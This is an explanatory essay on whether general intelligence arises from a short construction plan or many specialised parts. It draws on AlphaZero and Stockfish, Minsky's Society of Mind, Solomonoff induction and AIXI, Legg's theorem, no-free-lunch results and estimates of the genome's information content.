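# Is General Intelligence Built from a Simple Plan or a Complex Architecture?

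## What the question asks and who has answered it

General intelligence is competence across many unfamiliar tasks. A person who has it can pick up a language, find the way round a strange town, mend a pump or follow a proof, without special preparation for each. Researchers disagree about what produces it. Some think a few general mechanisms are enough, given sufficient size and experience, while others think a mind needs many specialised parts, each designed or evolved for its own job. The dispute spans psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, and predates today's AI systems.

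The question arises because the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The brain has on the order of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, and an adult's brain also holds a vocabulary, a trade and decades of memories. Yet every brain develops from one fertilised egg. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch between the brain's wiring and the genome at a factor of a million or more.

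### Plan and product

Distinguishing the construction plan from learned content resolves much of the puzzle. The construction plan is everything that must be in place before learning starts: the initial structure, the learning rules, and the built-in goals or drives. Learned content is the knowledge and skill that a system acquires from experience or data. Each has a description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down, and the two lengths can differ greatly.

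In animals the genome carries much of the plan. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare it to the compressed code inside an image-generating network. After training on many pictures of horses, such a network can unpack a short code into a picture of a new horse. In this analogy, evolution does the compressing and embryonic development does the unpacking. Mitchell and Cheney prefer this to the usual metaphors. A blueprint matches its building part for part, but the genome has no such match with the body. A recipe comes closer, because a baker only sets up the right conditions and leaves the rest to chemistry. They leave open how much of the work the self-organising chemistry of cells does by itself.

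That open point affects any attempt to measure a plan, because a plan's length always depends on the kind of builder that will follow it. A cake recipe is short partly because it leaves out the physics of ovens, and a computer program is short partly because the programming language and the chip do much that the program doesn't spell out.

### Four things that go by the name "architecture"

Arguments about simple and complex minds often depend on what "architecture" means, and people use the word for at least four different things. These are easy to tell apart in neural networks.

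A neural network is a large set of simple, connected computing units. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes such networks as inspired by the brain's neurons but not simulations of them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, then measures how wrong the network's output is and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these two steps a huge number of times.

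The learning rule is the procedure for adjusting the weights. The initial structure is the layout of units and connections before any training, which engineers usually call the network's architecture. The LSTM, the standard design for text until the late 2010s, reads one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a stretch of text with one another and calculates how much each should count in interpreting the others. Most large language models (networks that learn to predict text and then usually get further training to follow instructions and solve tasks) are transformers. An LSTM and a transformer can train on the same text with the same learning rule, so comparing them is a way to compare initial structures.

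Size is another separate matter. Doubling the number of layers can double the size of the machine while changing only one number in the plan, so a system can be gigantic with almost no increase in description length. The last matter is the learned content, which is stored in the weights after training. Finding thousands of intricate, specialised circuits inside a trained network tells us about its content, but more work is needed to show that the plan was intricate too.

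### Two ways to play chess

For decades, for example, strong chess programs had a great deal of chess knowledge written into them. Stockfish, a champion program of 2016, judged a position by adding up features that people had devised, each with a tuned weight. The many features included the value of each piece, pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and the pair of bishops. Stockfish used other hand-written rules to decide which lines of play to search deeply and which to drop. It took its first moves from an opening book and, once only six or so pieces were left, played perfectly from a precomputed table.

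Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did without all of this. Their program, AlphaZero, starts as a neural network with random weights. The network takes in a board position and gives out a set of move probabilities, **p**, and a prediction of the game's result, *v*. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, running 800 simulations for each move during training, and returns a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the result *z* as a loss (−1), a draw (0) or a win (+1). Training then adjusts the weights θ so as to shrink

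*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the predicted result approaches the real one. The second falls as the network's immediate guess at a move approaches the search's choice. The third discourages large weights. The improved network then plays the next batch of games against itself, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. When training ended, after nine hours and 44 million games, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Training used a large amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations performed), with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. The plan included the rules of chess, a network layout that fits the grid of the board, a way of encoding moves, the typical number of legal moves and a cap on the length of games. It contained little else about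 chess, and nearly the same settings worked for Go and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined a version of the program whose layers hold more than 20 million weights. At every layer and at many points in training, they fitted probes, simple formulas that try to read a given chess concept off the network's internal activity. The probes recovered many concepts that nobody had programmed. Early in training, the network's judgement of a position tracked mainly material (who has more pieces), and king safety and mobility became important only later. Probes measure correlation, so they cannot prove that the network uses these concepts to choose its moves. They do show that its weights had come to hold information that Stockfish's programmers took years to write down by hand.

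AlphaZero's plan works for three board games, but it produces a narrow specialist in each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, and Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game. AlphaZero therefore does not show that an equally short plan could produce competence across unfamiliar tasks. A program can also generate unlimited experience of chess because the game has exact rules and an indisputable score, which most of life lacks.

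Stockfish, which regularly wins the computer chess championships, now combines learning with human design. Its developers added a neural network for judging positions, and in 2023 they deleted the hand-written judging rules. According to Stockfish's note on that change, *Remove classical evaluation*, the rules made up roughly a quarter of the code, and removing them lowered playing strength by about two points on the Elo scale. In one test of 100,000 games, the version without the rules scored 49.7 per cent against the old one. The loss was so small partly because the program by then used the rules only in lopsided positions. Since version 16.1, Stockfish has judged positions with neural networks alone. People still design its search, though, and choose some of the networks' inputs. Stockfish 19 gained strength from new inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

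### Why test scores do not settle it

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to *g*, a single statistical factor that typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a set of mental tests. It reflects the fact that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which does not show that the brain contains one general mechanism. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes three possible explanations for these correlations. The first is a shared cause, such as processing speed. The second is overlap, in which each test draws on many small processes and any two tests have some of them in common, though no process is general. The third is mutualism, in which abilities that began independent become correlated because they strengthen each other during development. For example, a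 larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to learn words. In their simplest versions, the one-factor and mutualism models predict exactly the same correlations, so scores from a single occasion cannot separate them, but following people over time can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, and finds that mutualism fitted their progress best. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes similar evidence from 160 Chinese schoolchildren. Even a firm verdict would explain only why people differ, because a mechanism that every human brain had in equal measure would not contribute to these correlations, however much intelligence depended on it.

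### The two positions and the ground between

Alan Turing made an early case for a simple plan in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He imagined the child's brain as like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He presented this as a hope about how much programming the job would take. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a more recent case for a simple plan, based on AI's track record.

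Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, held the opposite view. His theory, the Society of Mind, treats a mind as a large population of simple and very different processes, which he called agents. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book on the theory, Minsky writes that no trick makes people intelligent and that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle." *Examining the Society of Mind*, a later study of the theory, stresses that Minsky declined to look for a universal method of inference, an all-purpose way of representing things, or a unifying mathematical theory.

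Minsky had two main reasons for thinking that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms. The first came from evolution. In an interview, he compared the mind to the survival instinct. Animals behave as if they had such an instinct, he said, but they really have many mechanisms that each help in some situations, and "instinct" is only a name for the collection. The second reason came from anatomy. The brain has hundreds of regions with different internal arrangements, and many of them take part in demonstrably different mental activities.

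The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen discussed the anatomical argument in the mid-2010s in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks. He adds in Minsky's favour that some behaviours appear in every human culture, including music, the incest taboo and much of the structure of language. Together with the anatomy, these suggest that evolution wired a good deal of specialised behaviour into particular places in the brain. Nielsen still thinks it is too soon to side with Minsky. Comets, planets and tides looked like separate subjects until Newton explained them all with one law of gravitation, and different brain regions might likewise arise from common principles.

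This reply works because a complex brain could still have come from a simple plan. The brain's hundreds of distinct regions count against a short plan only if each region needed its own instructions, and Minsky's anatomical evidence doesn't show that. Nielsen's reply has a gap as well. Newton's example shows that a single law can explain varied phenomena, but many varied phenomena have no single law behind them. Minsky thought physics was a poor model for this reason, since a product of evolution may be an accumulation of separate solutions.

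Nielsen leans towards simplicity, partly because the genome is so much smaller than the wiring it gives rise to, but he calls this leaning a prejudice. His main reason is practical: researchers who bet on a simple answer try more things and so learn more, even if the bet is wrong. This argument gives no evidence about whether the answer is in fact simple. Nielsen also doubts the strong form of the idea, that someone will eventually find a program of up to a thousand lines, or a really easily described neural network, that implements artificial intelligence.

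The thousand-line threshold is useful because it gives "simple" a meaning that a person could check, at least roughly. But the count has to include any ready-made code the program calls, which can make the program much longer than it looks. A short program that must first learn from a huge amount of text still has a short plan, but the finished system depends heavily on what people wrote. AlphaZero did not depend on human work in this way, because its practice games came from the rules alone.

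Many positions lie between a single perfect principle and a large collection of unrelated tricks. A mind might have one general learning rule plus some inborn drives and biases. It might have a few dozen fairly general mechanisms. Or it might begin nearly uniform and become diverse as it learns, in which case Turing would be right about the child and Minsky about the adult. Nielsen's guess is also an intermediate position. He borrows a remark by the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said during a debate on AI in the 1980s that some of the developments under discussion might be a hundred Nobel prizes away. Nielsen takes this to mean that the ideas behind intelligence are simple and powerful, and that many of them are still undiscovered.

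## What mathematics says about simple universal learners

Mathematicians have studied an extreme case of a simple plan, a learner that can be defined in one line and could in principle learn anything a computer program could generate. No computer can run it, so the question for the dispute about minds is how much of this simplicity remains in a learner that a computer can run.

### Prediction by weighing programs

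The theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million bits that run 010101… have very low complexity, because a short program ("print 01 half a million times") produces them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no such short program, so the shortest one that produces them has to contain more or less the whole list. Most data are like the coin tosses, because long strings vastly outnumber short programs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that at most about one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

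Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory, turned it into a method of prediction in 1964. Suppose the bits so far are 010101. Solomonoff induction gives every possible program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then throws out every program whose output does not begin with 010101. It adds up the weights of the remaining programs that continue with 0, does the same for those that continue with 1, and uses the two totals as the odds for the next bit.

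Imagine that only two programs survive. One prints 01 for ever and is 10 bits long. The other prints 01 three times and then 1 for ever, and it needs 14 bits because it also has to store the place where the pattern changes. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If a 0 does arrive, the second program drops out. (The lengths are invented, and the real sum runs over infinitely many programs.)

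*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states that this method's total prediction error on a sequence cannot exceed a bound set by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The errors stop sooner when the source is simpler. But nobody can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and no general procedure can tell these from programs that are merely slow.

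### AIXI, an optimal agent on one line

An intelligent agent has to act as well as predict. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to action with a theoretical agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible in an environment about which it knows only that some program could simulate it. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the rule for its action at time *t* as follows, where the braces show what each max or Σ ranges over:

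aₜ = arg max{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*, output exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. This is Solomonoff induction with the agent's actions as an extra input. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until *m* steps ahead. Further left, each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max reflects the assumption that the agent will then make its best choice. The "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest score.

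As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that it gets the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted exponentially more. It can still do badly in some of them. The plan contains almost nothing about the world, and Paul Rosenbloom, a designer of cognitive architectures, places AIXI at the uniform extreme of such designs. But the plan leaves out the goal, since the rewards come from outside.

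However, AIXI is also uncomputable. Its model of the world can be approximated by estimates that rise step by step towards the right value, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the agent itself cannot be approximated this way. The formula also ignores how much computation thinking requires. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation to predict.

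Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, by replacing the two parts that are impossible to carry out. Their program samples some possible futures instead of examining all of them, using a search method related to AlphaZero's. It needed between 250 and 25,000 samples per decision to play near-optimally, depending on the task. It also considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones (32 to 96 in the experiments), rather than every program, and gives smaller models more weight.

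This agent learned eight small tasks by trial and error, without being told the rules, and came close to the best possible play. In one task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent can listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time but carries a small penalty, and it has to learn that the information is worth the penalty. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, it reached the best average winnings available against an expert opponent after about five million cycles of experience. Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

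One short design learned to play mazes, poker and Pac-Man, which gives some support to the idea of a simple plan. But Veness and colleagues chose how much the agent remembered, how far ahead it planned and how much it explored separately for each task, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. A later version, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), makes it easier for people to supply background knowledge, which may well help but also makes the plan longer.

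### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, concluded in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable method, however clever, can be both simple and universal. This holds even if the learner has unlimited time, memory and data, and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

The proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the next bit is 1. The result is 101010…, and the predictor is wrong about every bit. The same method works against any computable predictor. A program can generate the sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far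 and writing the opposite of its guess. This program is the predictor plus a few fixed lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

Now suppose that a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It cannot learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. But the sequence's complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the complexity of the predictor and *c* is the small cost of the extra lines. It follows that

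K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Random guessing does not avoid this requirement, because the adversary can write whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

The complexity the theorem demands can be mostly stored data rather than a complex architecture like Minsky's collection of specialised agents. Legg describes a predictor that meets the requirement with very few bits to spare. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and copies the output of one that fits the sequence so far. Nearly all of its length goes on storing a single enormous number, the count of those programs that keep producing output for ever. The requirement also depends on having to learn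 *every* sequence, since a trivial predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

The usual reply is that natural sequences are not designed to defeat a particular learner. A result in Legg's paper supports this reply. After *n* bits, one short predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits so far. It eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th bit can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough *n*. So the sequences that require a complex predictor take an enormous amount of computation to produce. At the hundredth bit, 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰ steps. There is little reason to think that weather or speech comes from processes that require so much computation.

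But this short predictor is far too slow to use, and could need more than 10⁶⁰ steps for one guess after 100 bits. An adversary can again defeat a fast predictor by reversing each guess, because the reversal adds almost no computation and the resulting sequence takes about as much computation to produce as the predictor takes to run. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count time. The reply must then rest on the claim that nature doesn't happen to produce the troublesome sequences. That seems reasonable for weather but less safe for rivals, since an opponent who can anticipate a player's moves has good reason to exploit them.

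### Why no learner can start from nothing

The no-free-lunch theorems concern what a plan must contain. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the example of an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it maps 0.

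Most people would guess 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. One such function is the remainder when *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 is divided by 19, which gives 9. If all functions are equally likely, the observations give no information about the next case. In general, no learner beats chance on unseen cases when we average over all possible problems. A learner needs some inductive bias, a prior tendency to expect certain patterns over others.

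Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience can't supply the bias from nothing, because learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function, in which only those that answer correctly survive each day. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can refine a bias only if the initial population already favors some functions over others. They suggest that this was the case in real biology, because simple molecular machines arise more often than complicated ones.

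So Turing's notebook cannot be completely blank. Some people go further and argue from the theorems that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorems average over all possible data, nearly all of which is incompressible noise, whereas real data are highly compressible. A general preference for simple patterns could then work across many subjects.

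They tested whether neural networks have such a preference. In one experiment, they arranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays as if the entries were pixels, then trained networks designed for images on them. The networks still generalised well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure that the design exploits. In another, they found that the probabilities the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences fell exponentially as the sequences became more complex. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but GPT-2 models with random weights, which had seen no data, also favoured simple repeating sequences. This second result is better evidence about the networks' design, though the sequences were only ten symbols long.

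Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that choosing among 100 million learning methods requires little data. With 20,000 test examples, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the chosen method's measured error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. Specifying one method out of 100 million takes only about 27 bits. A plan could therefore include many learners and use experience to choose among them, although it would also have to describe each one.

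### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "general intelligence" describes any mechanism. He made this argument in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is clever depends on whether the team wants to win or lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and expects better and better gadgets instead of a "wonder algorithm".

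Aaronson answered that an AI simulating Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed would surely count as superintelligent under any definition. Pinker responded that Einstein was no genius about world politics, and that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps with a search through exponentially many theories. Aaronson pointed out that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search. This part of the exchange has little bearing on whether general intelligence is built from a simple plan, because the simulation would copy an adult brain with all its learned content.

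In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson gave a more relevant reply. He imagined a 19th-century sceptic asking why anyone would expect a single device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. The general-purpose computer does all of these, so one mechanism can serve many unrelated goals. Pinker could fairly answer that a computer does each job only after someone writes software for it, whereas a general learner would have to acquire the equivalent from experience.

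Legg and Hutter proposed a normative model of general intelligence in 2007, although Pinker later wrote that no logician had ever outlined one. They scored an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. The model treats intelligence as relative to goals and environments, as Pinker demanded, and then averages over them. Pinker is right that somebody or something has to supply the goals, and in an animal they belong to the construction plan. The average also depends on the weights, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts testing agents in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to simplicity.

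### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that specifying *Hamlet* takes the whole text for someone who has never come across it, but only three words for someone who knows it by heart. The invariance theorem, a standard result, limits this dependence. Any universal programming language can simulate any other with a translator program, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters for very long data, but Sterkenburg stresses that we can make it as large as we like for a particular sequence by choosing the languages.

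The problem is worse for agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no such protection. The paper shows how to choose a reference machine for any computable behaviour, such as always turning left, so that a heavily weighted program describes a world like the ordinary one, except that any departure from this behaviour brings zero reward for ever. AIXI will then turn left for as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that the punishment does not exist. The paper also shows that changing the reference machine can push AIXI's score on the Legg–Hutter measure close to the minimum, and the score of any computable behaviour close to the maximum.

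Bennett (2025), in the thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines*, disputes the link between simplicity and learning. Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of a rule's form, while generalisation depends on what the rule does, and that with a suitable language every rule can take an equally simple form. Bennett recommends choosing the weakest rule that works, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. In Bennett's experiments, the weakest rules generalised at 110 to 500 per cent of the rate of the simplest rules. To explain why preferring simplicity works as well as it does, Bennett suggests that a physical system can hold only a limited set of forms, and that processes such as natural selection tend to give the simple ones to weak, widely useful rules.

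Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative, so they measure a program's length relative to the information a learner already has access to. They prove that a rival learner can predict better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. They also see some evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks such comparisons explain very little, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine.

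The lengths of two plans can be compared meaningfully if both are written in the same language, as when one Python program is shorter than another. A genome and a Python program have no common language, so comparing their lengths also depends on the length of the instructions needed to translate between them, which is unknown.

### Limited compute and experience

None of these theorems gives the length of the shortest plan for a learner with a realistic amount of computation. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a suitable measure, work-bounded complexity, which is the length of the shortest additional input that lets a system, starting from its current state, reach a required level of performance on a task within a given amount of computation. Allowing more computation can only reduce this length or leave it unchanged. Legg's slow predictor is an extreme case, with a very short plan that requires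 an impractically large amount of computation. A system with very little time needs more of the answers, or shortcuts to them, in place beforehand.

Limited experience also constrains a learner. Legg's theorem does not account for how long learning takes. Legg suggested that future work restrict both the predictors and the sequences and study how quickly the predictors learn, but he warned that this analysis would be much harder. The definition of work-bounded complexity does not give a figure for a learner with the computing power of a brain and the experience of a childhood.

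## How much information the genome can hold

Evolution has produced a learner that needs only a brain's computing power and a childhood's experience, and most of what a human inherits comes through the genome. The number of letters in the genome therefore puts a rough upper limit on the length of the plan for building a human. The calculation is easy, but people often conclude more from it than it supports.

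### From letters to megabytes

A human genome is a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four chemical letters (A, C, G or T). Picking one of four takes two bits, so the total is

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds this up to a gigabyte, or about an hour of streaming video. Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the second adds little new information. David Haussler of the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute says in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* that people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA with each other.

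Much of this DNA seems to do nothing. Only about 2 per cent codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where cells make those proteins, and biologists estimate how much by looking for places where natural selection has removed changes. If mutations at a site tend to harm their carriers, the site presumably has a function. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for such places by comparing insertions and deletions in pairs of mammal genomes. Their estimate of 8.2 per cent gives

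0.082 × 775 megabytes ≈ 64 megabytes

*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses variation among living people instead, which can also reveal DNA that became important only recently. It infers that mutations in about 7 to 9 per cent of the noncoding genome are harmful, though most are only slightly so. The earlier comparisons between species that it reviews give estimates of 5 to 10.7 per cent, or about 39 to 83 megabytes.

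Some biologists think the functional share is much larger. Cells copy over 75 per cent of the genome into RNA, and *“Dark” or “Junk”?* (Cai, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether these copies have undiscovered uses or are noise from imprecise copying. *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* argues that not all the copying is due to chance, though a copy can exceed the noise level and still be useless. Even if all of the copied DNA had a function, it would hold less than 600 megabytes.

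### Why the genome cannot list the wiring

To record a connection in the brain, we have to say which neuron it leads to. With 100 billion neurons to choose from, Zador calculates that this takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. For 100 trillion connections, the list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and about 7 million times the capacity of its functional 64 megabytes. The list also leaves out how strong each connection is.

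The full wiring of a small nervous system can fit in a genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). The wiring is also largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, so the genome might work almost like a lookup table.

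A human genome has to contain rules for growth and learning instead of a list of every connection. Such rules can be far shorter than the list. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Adding a rule that neurons connect only to neighbours with a different molecular marker makes the pattern more intricate. Development also involves chance, so one genome can lead to many different wirings. Zador's laboratory explores this in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024).

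The 460 terabytes is the space needed to list an arbitrary wiring, one with no patterns that would allow a shorter description. A real brain's wiring could be much more regular, so its Kolmogorov complexity could be much lower. The calculation therefore cannot show how much of the wiring comes from inherited rules and how much from chance or experience.

### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

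The part of the genome that matters most for human intelligence may be the part that chimpanzees lack. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen put the difference between the two genomes at 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this difference concerns the brain, so he assumed half for the sake of argument. The resulting 125 million bits (about 16 megabytes) are equivalent to 25 million words of English, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible.

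The 125 million matches figures from the first draft of the chimpanzee genome. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, counted about 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions or deletions. These insertions and deletions add up to about 90 million letters, according to Varki and Altheide in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*.

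That draft was weak on repetitive DNA, which is hard to piece together. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) filled in nearly all of the missing stretches for six ape species. They found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species. *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) uses their data to give a figure of 13.3 to 14.9 per cent for humans and chimpanzees, which is 410 to 460 million letters. Applying Nielsen's method to that figure would give 410 to 460 million bits for the brain, more than three times his original estimate.

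But this method is a poor measure of what separates the two species. By the same count, chimpanzee genomes differ from one another by 8.8 per cent and gorilla genomes by up to 13.8 per cent. Since two gorillas can differ by about as much as a human and a chimpanzee, most of the unmatched DNA can hardly explain the difference between human and chimpanzee minds. A single mutation can add or remove thousands of letters, and Yoo and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch to the technical difficulty of aligning repeats. Where the human and chimpanzee genomes line up, only about 1.2 per cent of the letters differ.

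It makes more sense to count edits than letters. The 2005 figures give about 40 million edits. Recording the place and content of each edit takes roughly 10 bits when they are this close together. If 8.2 per cent of them fall in functional DNA, about 3.3 million might matter, and they take up some 33 million bits, or 4 megabytes, for the whole body. This estimate is very rough. Long insertions of new sequence would raise it, and the slower rate of change in functional DNA would lower it. Some of the duplicated DNA probably matters too, since Yoo and colleagues list several human-specific genes, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

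Neither count measures the effects of the differences. A small change in the DNA that switches genes on and off can affect many traits at once, so a few thousand bits could in principle have a large effect on intelligence. We also can't infer the length of the whole plan from the length of the differences. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part that chimpanzees lack, but he concedes that they may lie in what the two species share. In that case the relevant plan is much closer to the full 64 megabytes.

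### Does a small genome mean simple rules?

The genome cannot list the brain's wiring, but the rules it holds could still be complex, because 64 megabytes is enough for a large program. By Nielsen's conversion, it equals about 120 King James Bibles. His threshold for a truly simple algorithm is a thousand lines of code, which would take up about 40 kilobytes at 40 characters per line, or 1,600 times less. Nielsen concludes only that a group of specialists could probably understand the brain's basic principles between them.

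The genome's size clearly does not rule out even a mind like the one Minsky described, with hundreds of specialised parts. If half of the functional DNA concerns the brain, and the brain has 300 regions with separate instructions, each region could have more than 100 kilobytes to itself. The real division is unknown, and many genes work in several organs at once.

The plan may be much shorter than the limit, because functional DNA is redundant. For example, three letters can carry six bits, but in a gene for a protein they only select one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes about 4.4 bits. Genes that arose as copies of other genes repeat much of their sequence, and at many sites more than one letter would work. Nielsen suggests that most of the bits might only fine-tune minor details, in which case the core principles could be far more compact.

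Other considerations push the estimate up. DNA produces nothing without a living egg cell to read it, just as the short code for Mitchell and Cheney's horse is useless without the trained network that unpacks it. The mother's genome encodes most of the egg's proteins, so we shouldn't count those twice. But the genome doesn't have to specify the chemistry that folds proteins and guides growing nerve fibres, while a programmer might have to write out its effects. The environment also supplies information, so a genome can be shorter if every infant will see light and hear speech.

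So the 64 megabytes are neither a firm maximum for an equivalent computer program nor a good estimate of the brain's essential principles.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what one generation can pass to the next. He thinks animals inherit a great deal of evolved structure as well as a way of learning, because many can do complicated things with hardly any experience. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

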